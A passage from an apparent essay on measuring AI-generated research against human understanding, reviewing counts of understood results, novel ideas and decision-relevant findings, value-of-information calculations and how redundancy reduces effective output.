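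The reply works for software but not for all of medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. No specialist had the explanation either. Heidari and Mohseni accept such uses, and would let doctors use an AI-found treatment that had passed clinical trials while others worked on explaining it. In exceptional emergencies, they would even let researchers skip understanding during the research itself, if stakeholders decided so democratically, disclosed it and gave the results priority for later study. They concede that explaining treatments that already work takes resources away from finding new ones. If a field counted only understood results, a life-saving drug would not count until someone had worked out its mechanism, which seems wrong.

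Another objection is that AI systems might themselves belong to the scientific community, so that their understanding would count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends, and that people cannot judge or correct what only a machine understands. The question is simpler for the gap ratio, because its denominator is human comprehension by definition. Heidari and Mohseni also reject the suggestion that an AI that knew human values perfectly could decide which questions matter. They argue that even a perfect prediction of an election would not replace the vote, and that people should likewise settle research priorities by deliberating. The same reasoning would apply to the weights in a count of results.

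Mathematics has faced a milder version of the problem. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, checking more cases than any person could. Mathematicians debated whether this was a proof. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they eventually accepted it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. Heidari and Mohseni warned in October 2026 that machine proofs might come with no strategy that humans understood. The Riemann proof falls in between, because people can now describe its strategy but cannot yet fully explain its main estimate. Anyone who needs only the truth of the hypothesis, as Neroli did, can already use the result, but a number theorist who wants to adapt the method must first work out how the estimate is proved.

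## Novel ideas as the unit

A novel idea is a question, method, concept or explanation that is not already in the recorded literature. Ideas seem closer than papers or proofs to what people want from research. Number theorists who want to build on the Riemann proof, for example, need its ideas, such as the chains of theta lifts, more than its 17 million lines of code. But nobody has found a reliable way to count ideas.

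An idea can be new to its producer, new to the literature or new in kind. When Aletheia proved results about Erdős problems that mathematicians had already published, the proofs were new to Aletheia at most. An idea that nobody has recorded before is new to the literature, even if it is a small variation on a known method. An idea that is new in kind lets people ask questions they could not ask before. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of plate tectonics. Geologists once tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers on cooling would not have led them to the idea that continents move.

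Novelty is also different from value. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, use "creativity" only for work that is both novel and useful. By this definition, a program that joined nouns at random would produce many novel combinations, but almost none would be creative because almost none would be useful.

### Where one idea ends

Ideas have no agreed boundaries, so two people counting the ideas in the same paper could easily get different numbers. Natural selection, for example, could count as one idea or as three: that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Papers and theorems have clearer boundaries, since a paper has a first and a last page and a theorem has a statement.

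An idea's worth may also become clear only years later. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. Researchers who study citations call such papers "sleeping beauties". A yearly count of important ideas would have left out Mendel's for 34 years.

The human side of the gap ratio is no easier to measure, because people pick up ideas from talks, textbooks and colleagues, often without reading the original paper. Researchers have therefore measured novelty indirectly, mostly on the production side.

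### New phrases in titles

New ideas often need new names. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) used this to estimate the range of concepts in 20 million articles from physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She removed general words such as "study" and "effect" from the titles and treated the remaining phrases, of up to three words, as concepts. She then counted the distinct phrases in batches of 10,000 phrases, each drawn from about 3,000 articles. The batch size needs to be fixed because a larger body of text contains more distinct phrases simply by being larger.

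Over periods of 67 to 125 years, the number of articles published each year rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of distinct phrases per batch rose only a few times over. During the Second World War, American physicists published a fifth as many papers as before, but those papers covered as wide a range of concepts. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent*, a 2024 study, reports the same slow growth in computational linguistics. It also identifies a weakness in the count, since some phrases are much more informative than others.

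These figures are good evidence that paper counts exaggerate the growth of ideas, but they measure the number of distinct concepts in a fixed-size batch, not in the whole literature. A batch of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 distinct ones. If a field grew from 5,000 equally common concepts to 50,000, the number found in each batch would only about double, from 4,300 to 9,100. Milojević found much the same trend with larger batches, so this ceiling probably doesn't explain the slow growth. But the number of concepts in a whole year's literature may still have grown faster than the number in a batch.

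The method also counts synonyms as separate concepts, and it cannot compare fields because researchers title papers differently in each field. It would be a poor measure of machine output, since a language model can give every small variation a new name. Ding and colleagues use a stricter version that counts a new phrase only if at least one later paper reuses it, but a machine could meet that condition by writing the later paper itself.

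### Unusual combinations of references

Many new ideas combine old ones, and a paper's reference list shows some of what its authors combined. For each pair of journals in the list, one common measure compares how often papers cite both journals with how often they would by chance, given how often papers cite each one. A paper scores as novel if its list contains pairs that are rare relative to chance.

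Ding and colleagues used this measure and the count of new phrases to ask whether AI brings new combinations or new concepts. They studied 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024, about 700,000 of which used AI in the research. After adjusting for field, year, team size and similar factors, they found that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that others reused.

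The difference depended on how researchers used AI. Papers that applied an existing AI model as a tool had an advantage of 19.1 points in combinations but only 2.3 in new phrases. For papers that adapted a model to a problem in their field, the figures were 12.0 and 10.2. This suggests that researchers who adapt a model are more likely to arrive at new concepts, although ambitious researchers may just be more willing to adapt one.

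The advantage in combinations may be partly an artefact. A crop scientist who runs a standard image classifier has to cite machine-learning papers next to papers on wheat, which makes the reference list unusual even if the idea is routine. Ding and colleagues studied research that people did with AI, so their results do not show how novel a machine's own ideas are.

### Distance between texts

A language model can turn a text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. An analyst can therefore score an idea's novelty as 1 minus its cosine similarity to earlier work.

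This takes little enough computation to apply to millions of ideas, but it measures difference of any kind, so nonsense can be farther from the literature than a good idea. "This drug slows the disease" can also be very close to "this drug does not slow the disease", even though the second sentence might overturn what a field believes.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested the measure against scientists' own ratings. When a scientist had rated one idea as more novel than another, the more novel idea was also the more distant one only about half the time, about what chance would produce. Measures based on word overlap did no better, and neither did leading AI models asked to judge the ideas.

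### The disruption index

Citations offer another approach. The measure of disruption that Narayanan and Kapoor cite combines three counts of later papers:

disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

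Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 25 million papers in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021, published in Nature in 2023), using the citations each paper received in its first five years. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. Kohn and Sham's paper, which gave chemists and physicists a way to calculate electronic structure, scored −0.22 because later researchers kept citing the theorems it used. The work in both papers was recognized with Nobel Prizes. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences.

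Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the fall to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. If 30 percent of papers in an old database lack references and the rest score 0, the average is 0.3. If better record-keeping then cuts that share to 3 percent, the average drops to 0.03, although science has not changed. Holst and colleagues opened 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had them. A bug in plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers with the maximum score from the original charts. When Holst and colleagues removed those papers, the decline almost disappeared.

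The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) that the critics had used a worse database. About a fifth of the entries that the team could match to other records were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in the original team's database, which had references for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, the index still fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning paper.

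Both sides seem partly right. A fall of 0.082 is substantial, but much smaller than the unadjusted falls of 0.48 and 0.36. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, Nature published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. The published criticism has a milder title than the 2024 version, as *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026) shows. According to the press article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the teams still disagree over whether the critics properly reconstructed the original data, which are not openly available.

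*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline, including some that don't use citation data. Three of the five people who compiled the list also wrote the original paper, but they include exceptions, such as a rise within AI research after 2014 and one analysis that found no clear trend after adjustments.

Even an accurate index may not measure new ideas. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences often come from relabelled ideas and missing citations. The scores also cannot be summed to count new ideas, because Kohn and Sham's paper would lower the total. The index needs years of citations, so it cannot measure how many new ideas machines produced this year.

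### Asking experts

Experts can judge an idea immediately, and they can compare human and machine ideas without knowing which is which. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Its results are dated because the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have long surpassed, but its design is still instructive.

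Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each proposed one way to improve the prompting of language models. For each proposal, an AI agent supplied an idea on the same topic. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style to hide their origin. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, which also covered a third set of AI ideas that one of the study's authors picked by hand. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

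The comparison probably understated what the researchers could do. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas, only slightly above the middle. The reviewers also did not agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to sort ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

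The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic before choosing the best. Si and colleagues treated an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, although the agent's instructions listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as it went on.

Counting only distinct ideas lowers the gap ratio. Suppose someone reads 100 of the 4,000 ideas at random. The ratio is 40 if every idea counts. If the 200 distinct ideas were equally common, the reader would see about 79 of them, and the ratio would be about 2.5. Both the 200 and the 2.5 depend on the threshold of 0.8, which Si and colleagues chose by looking at examples.

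### What happened when people tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of the same ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, one to each researcher, without revealing where the ideas came from. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from AI.

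| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not show that they were worse than the human ideas.

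The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did and notice missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea was called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", which a count of new phrases might record as a new concept, but a reviewer found that it did not do markedly better than a basic prompt for empathy. In six other cases, the AI proposed a study with human judges that was too expensive to run, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving these six out did not change the result.

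Scores before the experiments mostly predicted scores afterwards only weakly, which is a serious problem for any count that relies on expert ratings of untested ideas. But all the ideas were about prompting and came from the same 2024 model, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current systems.

### Thousands of scientists, and one favourite move

Bao and colleagues collected far more ratings from more fields. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle behind each one, and had 26 AI models propose hypotheses without seeing the author's own. They sent each author five of the hypotheses to rate. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and whether they would adopt the idea.

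The scientists who rated the ideas knew the problems unusually well, but they were not neutral. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An idea's probability affected their willingness to adopt it more than twice as strongly as its novelty did. A count of the ideas that scientists would adopt would therefore favour safe ones. The scientists rated only AI ideas, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

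It does show that, although scientists seldom hypothesise that something has no effect, every model did so even less often. Models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range of hypotheses than those that do not.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a different kind of narrowness. They gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers, asked for a new idea from each set, and sorted the results by type. The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12 percent of the human ideas but 47 to 64 percent of the models'. Extended reasoning strengthened this tendency in the two models they tested with it, which seems to contradict Bao and colleagues. But the two teams tested different models and measured different things. Ideas can differ widely in subject and wording and still all propose combining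 two existing methods.

The human ideas in this comparison had an advantage because they came from papers that had passed peer review, while each model had one attempt. Still, a model that mostly combines existing work may produce many ideas that are new to the literature but few that differ fundamentally from earlier ones.

### Are untested ideas worth counting?

The best argument for counting ideas is that other people build on them. Watson and Crick's double helix is useful to biologists who have never read the 1953 paper. A new question can be more valuable than the answers to a hundred old ones, but a count of verified results leaves it out.

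The argument against counting novel ideas is that untested ones take little effort to produce. At 103 hours each, testing the 200 distinct ideas on one of Si and colleagues' topics would take a researcher about 12 years. A machine could add thousands more in the meantime, and neither experts nor automatic measures can reliably pick the good ones before testing. If untested ideas counted, the gap ratio would depend mostly on spending, as it would with papers.

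Testing is becoming cheaper where experiments run on a computer. Sakana's system produced its accepted workshop paper for $140, and at that rate testing all 200 ideas would cost $28,000. Experts would still need more than 700 hours to review the results as thoroughly as in the 2025 study.

The case against counting untested ideas is stronger for proposed methods and hypotheses than for questions or concepts. A method that does not work is worth little except as a warning to others, so it makes sense to count methods only after they have been tested. A question cannot pass or fail an experiment in the same way. Its value depends on how people use it, and a count based on that use will always be years behind.

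## Decision-relevant findings as the unit

A decision-relevant finding is one that could change what a decision-maker chooses. The decision-maker may be a patient considering an operation, a ministry buying vaccines or a company choosing a battery design. Such a finding can be useful immediately if somebody has that choice to make, whereas a new question may take years to prove useful.

Such findings differ enormously in importance, so decision theorists also measure what each one is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a finding instead of before:

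value of information = Σ P(s) × max E[U(a) | s] − max E[U(a)]

Here *s* is a possible finding, P(*s*) is its probability, *a* is an option and U(*a*) is what that option turns out to be worth. E is the average over everything the decision-maker is unsure about, and "max" picks the best option. The formula averages the worth of the best option after each finding, weighted by how likely the finding is, and subtracts the worth of the best option now. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore a finding. But reading takes time, which can be worth more than the finding.

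In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer measured the value of information by the gain in expected utility, a scale that reflects a person's preferences and attitude to risk. Ronald Howard, writing from 1966, used the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the information. The two measures agree for someone indifferent to risk but can otherwise differ. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against the utility measure for comparisons between decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

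### A treatment that may not work

Suppose a treatment has a 40 percent chance of helping a patient, an outcome worth 100, and a 60 percent chance of harming them, an outcome worth −50. Declining it is worth 0. Accepting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 on average, so a patient who must choose now should accept. A patient who knew what the treatment would do would accept it only in the 40 percent of cases where it helps, for an average value of 40. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 30, which is the most any study can add.

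Now suppose the patient can first see a study that is right 80 percent of the time. It is favourable and right in 32 percent of cases, and favourable but wrong in 12 percent. After an unfavourable result, accepting would bring a loss on average, so the patient declines. Choosing this way is worth 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 50 = 26, so the study adds 16.

A second independent study of the same accuracy adds only 1.6, and a copy of the first study adds nothing. The independent study changes the choice only when it is favourable and the first was unfavourable. The two results then cancel out, so the patient is back at the original odds and should accept.

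| What the patient sees before choosing (invented figures) | Average result | Gain over choosing now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| One study | 26 | 16 |
| One study and a copy of it | 26 | 16 |
| Two independent studies | 27.6 | 17.6 |
| Three independent studies | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| The truth | 40 | 30 |

The third study adds about 5, more than the second, because it settles the cases in which the first two disagree.

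### Why the values do not add up

Each of the two independent studies is worth 16 on its own, but together they are worth 17.6, not 32. Adding separate values can also underestimate the total. A single study that is right only 55 percent of the time is worth nothing to this patient, who should accept the treatment even after an unfavourable result. Two such studies are worth about 1 together, because two unfavourable results are enough to change the choice. A finding's value therefore depends on what the decision-maker already knows, and a total depends on which findings they see together.

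The study's value also depends on the decision. For a patient who would lose only 10 if the treatment failed, accepting is the better choice whatever the first study finds, so the study is worth nothing. If a thousand patients like the original one face the choice, the same study is worth 16,000. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves more generally that one decision problem makes every possible source of information more valuable than a second problem does exactly when the first consists of the second plus an independent, parallel problem.

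A finding's value to decision-makers also depends on when it appears. In 1993 John Ioannidis, who studies the quality of medical research, began a review of the HIV drug zidovudine used on its own. Ioannidis (2016), in *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful*, recalls that the question was extremely relevant then and still important when a journal accepted the paper in late 1994. By the time the paper appeared in mid-1995, doctors had much better drug combinations, so the answer was of no value to them, even though the review was as correct as before.

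A simple count of decision-relevant findings avoids these calculations, but the count must include findings that could have changed a choice and did not. In the example, the first study is favourable 44 percent of the time, and the patient then accepts the treatment they would have accepted anyway. Counting only changed decisions would exclude these favourable studies, although they were as worth doing as the others.

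### The number needed to read

Doctors already filter research by its use in decisions, because none of them could read it all. McMaster University in Canada has run services for this purpose since the early 1990s. *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* (McKibbon, Wilczynski and Haynes, 2004) describes the process for 2000. Six trained readers searched 60,352 articles in 170 journals for studies of human health care with a clinically important outcome, suitable statistics and sound methods. A study of a diagnostic test, for example, had to compare the test with the best available standard in people with and without the disease. Practising clinicians then removed preliminary results, findings that doctors already applied, and studies of rare diseases or of treatments that were not readily available.

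Some 3,059 original studies and 1,073 reviews passed, with some articles counted more than once. Editors chose the most important articles to summarise in four summary journals. *ACP Journal Club*, the one for specialists in internal medicine, summarised 148.

McKibbon and colleagues used the term "number needed to read" for the number of articles a clinician must read to find one that is sound and relevant. In the 20 journals with the most useful articles, it was 13 or 14 when articles relevant to any area of health care counted. Other filters give very different numbers. *Do drug treatment POEMs report data in clinically useful ways?* estimates that a physician must read 36 articles on drug therapy to find a clinically helpful one. POEMs ("patient-oriented evidence that matters") are findings about outcomes such as survival, symptoms or quality of life that would change what many family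 doctors do. Ebell and Grad (2026), in *Top 20 Research Studies of 2025 for Primary Care Physicians*, report that a team of six clinicians reviews more than 20,000 studies a year and found only 260 POEMs in 2025. One was that antibodies against amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, bring patients no meaningful benefit.

| What counts as useful | Articles searched | Articles per useful one |
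|---|---|---|
| Sound and relevant to any area of health care | The 20 most productive journals, 2000 | 13–14 |
| Clinically helpful evidence on a drug | Articles on drug therapy | 36 |
| Likely to change primary care | More than 20,000 studies, 2025 | At least 77 |
| Summarised for internal medicine | 60,352 articles, 2000 | 408 |

The strictest filter makes the reading load manageable. Surveys cited by McKibbon and colleagues found that doctors read for three or four hours a week, or about 180 hours a year. At five minutes each, the 60,352 articles would have taken about 5,000 hours, 28 times as long. The same 180 hours would have allowed more than an hour for each of the 148 articles that *ACP Journal Club* summarised. If machines had written all these articles, a specialist in internal medicine would have faced a gap ratio of 28 when counting articles, but could have kept up with the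 important findings.

McMaster has since automated part of the work. *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit* (Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searches about 125 journals every night and a language model, trained on past appraisals, that picks out the articles likely to meet the criteria. The model finds 99 percent of the articles that meet them and cuts manual appraisal by 60 percent. Staff appraise the articles it selects. Practising clinicians from a pool of about 6,000 score each article in their field from 1 to 7 for relevance and for newsworthiness (useful new information). Articles that score at least 4 go out by email.

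These scores correspond roughly to two of the things that determine the value of information: its bearing on the clinician's decisions (relevance) and what the clinician already knows (newsworthiness). In *Second-Order Peer Review of the Medical Literature for Clinical Practitioners*, Haynes, Cotoi and colleagues (2006) analysed clinicians' ratings of 5,892 articles. The clinicians found systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies, more relevant than original studies but less informative. Neither score measures how much a patient would gain, so a small improvement for millions and a large one for a few can receive the same rating.

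There is less evidence that filtering improves decisions. *McMaster PLUS* (Haynes, Holland and colleagues, 2006), a trial with 203 doctors in Northern Ontario, found that alerts raised the share of doctors using an online library each month by 57 percent, relative to doctors who had the library without alerts. The two groups did not differ in how useful they said the service was. *Increasing the quantity and quality of searching for current best evidence* puts clinicians' adoption of even proven advances in treatment at around half or less. If doctors acted on the study for only half of the patients in the earlier example, the average gain would be 8, not 16.

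### Why most clinical research fails the test

Ioannidis calls clinical research useful if it can lead to a favourable change in decisions, alone or combined with other studies. He argues that most of it is not useful by that standard, even when its findings are true. Roughly a million clinical trial papers had been published by 2016. He blames the design of studies more than their results, since a good trial should help somebody make a decision whatever the result.

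He lists eight features of useful research, several of which match parts of the formula. The health problem must be serious enough for the choice to matter, and researchers must first establish what earlier studies found. The study must be large and long enough to be informative, but the median randomised trial published in 2006 had only 36 people in each arm. It should also resemble real medical practice, address what patients care about, and be feasible, worth its cost and open to checking.

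Ioannidis estimates that fewer than 1 percent of clinical studies are informative enough, and that fewer than 1 percent are realistic enough. Most studies meet only the requirement of feasibility. He drew these broad ranges from many surveys of the literature and did not count the studies that pass all eight tests, so his figures are better evidence that useful studies are scarce than of how scarce they are.

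Small studies could still be valuable together, like the two 55 percent studies in the example. Ioannidis doubts that combining them helps much in practice, because the combined analysis may inherit their biases and add its own. The example also assumed that the studies' errors were independent. If both studies made the same mistake for the same reason, the second would be closer to a copy of the first.

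He also found fewer than ten cases in which researchers had used the value of information to plan real studies. Estimating that value for one trial requires probabilities and patients' preferences for every outcome, so doing it for thousands of machine-written findings would be a large research project of its own.

### One drug in a Phase 3 trial

Machines can propose drugs much faster than trials can show whether doctors should prescribe them. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Phase 3 trials are the large tests that regulators usually require before approving a drug. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

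Insilico Medicine used one AI program to identify a target protein and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. The company had a candidate ready for preclinical work in under 18 months. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial, the volume of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. A Phase 3 trial will follow patients for 52 weeks to see whether the drug slows the loss of lung capacity. It is due to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

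Insilico's platform has contributed to more than 33 preclinical candidates, and rentosertib is the first to reach Phase 3. A count of candidates would therefore be more than thirty times as high as a count of drugs in Phase 3, though this ratio is not a success rate, since others may get there later. Doctors cannot yet base routine treatment decisions on any of them.

The Phase 2a result has already informed the company's decision to pay for a larger trial, so a finding can count for a company but not yet for a doctor. An invention is also worth more than the information about it. In the hypothetical example, the treatment's existence is worth 10 to a patient with no alternative, even before further study, and a count of findings alone omits that value.

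### Research without a decision in view

The value of information can in principle include decisions that people will make decades from now, but nobody can list them, so basic research tends to score close to zero. Ioannidis exempts speculative, "blue-sky" research from his criteria for this reason. He also mentions work on a rare inherited form of high cholesterol, which identified a biological pathway that may help treat many other patients. Ozonoff and Grandjean (2020), in *What is useful research?*, add that even in public health, people often cannot tell whether an article is useful until after it is published.

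Researchers disagree about how often basic research leads to clinical advances. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps concluded in the 1970s that 40 percent of the articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, which is critical of such research, cites later work that put the share of basic research at between 2 and 21 percent and called the original method unreliable. Even if the share is low, basic research can still be valuable, because one essential discovery can matter more than hundreds of minor clinical studies. A yearly count of decision-relevant findings would therefore be a poor guide to how much basic research to fund.

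Mathematics is an even harder case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 confirmed what most mathematicians already expected, so it gives few people outside the field a reason to act differently. A disproof would have changed more plans. The proof can still affect which problems number theorists work on, and its methods may have uses that nobody can name yet.

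### Whose decisions count

The number needed to read depends on the reader even within one journal. In 2000, a specialist in internal medicine had to read 61 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to find one that *ACP Journal Club* summarised. A general nurse had to read all 1,530 to find one that the equivalent nursing journal summarised.

People who filter for the same readers also disagree. McKibbon and colleagues compared the 45 journals that supplied their summaries for family doctors with those from which another team had drawn POEMs, and only 23 journals appeared on both lists. Part of the difference arose because the teams had searched different journals, so the overlap does not measure how often they would disagree about the same article.

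Anyone who wants a single total must therefore decide how much each person's decisions count. Using prices would not avoid this choice. If wealthy patients can pay ten times as much to learn whether a treatment works, a finding about their disease looks ten times as valuable, even if the health at stake is the same.

### What the filter never sees

People can judge the relevance only of findings that reach them. In a study that McKibbon and colleagues describe, obstetricians and gynaecologists looked for figures on oral contraceptives and cancer and expected to find them in their own specialty's journals. Of 3,735 articles, 27 contained such figures, and only four were in obstetrics and gynaecology journals. A specialist who read just those journals would have missed most of the evidence without noticing.

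Automated filters can repeat the mistake. The 99 percent success rate of McMaster's model is measured against earlier human appraisals, so it cannot reveal useful articles that the appraisers would also have rejected. It also doesn't cover journals outside the search. The formula has a similar limitation. It compares only the options a decision-maker has thought of, so it assigns no value in advance to a finding that suggests an entirely new one.

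Checking a random sample of rejected articles would give some idea of what a filter misses. If specialists re-read 500 of the roughly 56,000 articles that failed in 2000 and found five useful ones, the filter probably missed about 560 in total. The check would still miss findings whose importance the specialists could not recognise.

### When the user is a machine

The formula requires only options, probabilities and preferences, so the user of a finding can be another machine. Suppose an AI agent runs 1,000 experiments to find a better catalyst and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The agent then recommends one catalyst, and a chemical company adopts it. All 1,000 results informed the agent's decisions, but people made only one decision. If people learn only the recommendation, the gap ratio is 1,000 when the agent's choices count and 1 when only human choices do.

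One reason to count the agent's choices is De Lara's result that an additional independent decision can make a finding more valuable and never less so. Another is that an agent can read a study that improves a choice only slightly, like the second one in the treatment example, with almost no effort, whereas a doctor may not have time for it. But the 1,000 results matter to people mainly because they lead to a better catalyst, so adding their values to the recommendation's would count the same benefit twice. A machine could also inflate the count by dividing one experiment into ten small choices.

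Human comprehension also becomes harder to define. A doctor may rely on a program that has processed all 20,000 studies from a given year and suggests a treatment for each patient. The findings can then improve the doctor's decisions even though the doctor has read none of them. A measure based on what the doctor has absorbed would show a very large gap, even if every patient received the best available treatment.

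## How repeated output reduces the count

A patient who has already seen a study gains nothing from a copy of it, but the copy still adds one to a count of papers. Repeats inflate counts of proofs, ideas and findings in the same way. Redundancy is the share of output that repeats other output or the existing literature. Discounting for it gives an effective number, which is the number of fully distinct or independent items that would provide as much information as the larger, overlapping set.

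### Where repetition comes from

A system can repeat itself. The agent in Si and colleagues' study wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Two systems can produce the same idea. A system can also reproduce something people have already published, as Aletheia did with several Erdős problems.

Suppose two systems produce 1,000 ideas each, but many are repeats and each system has only 400 distinct ideas. The systems share 100 of these, so together they have 700. If people have already published 200 of the 700, only 500 of the original 2,000 ideas are new, and the redundancy is 75 percent.

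Each source of repetition takes different data to detect. A company can find a system's repetitions in its own logs. To find overlap between systems, someone has to pool the output of rival companies. Overlap with the literature is often the hardest to find, because the earlier version may use different words or appear in an obscure paper. The distinction also matters to buyers, because a laboratory that already has one of the two systems would gain only 300 of the other's 400 distinct ideas, and fewer if people have already published some of those 300.

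### Picking from a limited pool

Suppose a system picks at random from K equally likely ideas and does so N times. One pick misses a given idea with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N picks miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. For large K this is close to e^(−N/K), which gives

distinct ideas ≈ K × (1 − e^(−N/K))

If ideas are picked at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, with repeats allowed, the first 1,000 picks yield about 632 distinct ideas. The next 1,000 picks add only about 233 more. After 5,000 picks, about seven ideas are still missing.

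Repetition increases if the system picks some ideas more often than others. If ten of the 1,000 ideas account for half of the picks, the first 1,000 picks yield about 403 distinct ideas instead of 632.

People also make some discoveries more often than others. When people independently find the same thing, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, sociologists call it a multiple discovery. If all discoveries were equally likely, and people made each one once on average, fewer than one in 1,000 would have six or more discoverers. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examines four collections of multiple discoveries, the largest with 1,434 cases. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were far more common than this kind of model predicts. One collection uses a loose definition, grouping influential papers that displaced the same earlier work, even though two papers can do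 that in different ways.

In practice, nobody knows K, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next pick will be a new idea. It is roughly the number of ideas seen exactly once divided by the number of picks so far. If 150 ideas have appeared exactly once in 1,000 picks, about 15 percent of the next few picks should be new.

The statistician Anne Chao later found an approximate minimum for the number of unseen items. It is the square of the number of items seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If the 1,000 picks contain 400 distinct ideas, of which 150 appeared once and 75 appeared twice, the pool holds at least about 150 more, for a total of 550.

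Both estimates assume that the system keeps picking ideas the same way. A new model or a different prompt could draw on another pool of ideas. Errors also inflate the estimates, because a garbled idea rarely matches any other and so looks like a rare one.

### A thousand estimates that count as ten

A different calculation applies when many studies estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a drug. Averaging them cancels out errors only if the errors differ. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two studies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the studies are equally precise, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one study. For independent studies it would be 1/n times. The n studies are therefore worth

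effective number of estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 studies count as about 10. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 studies count as | 1,000 count as | 1,000,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
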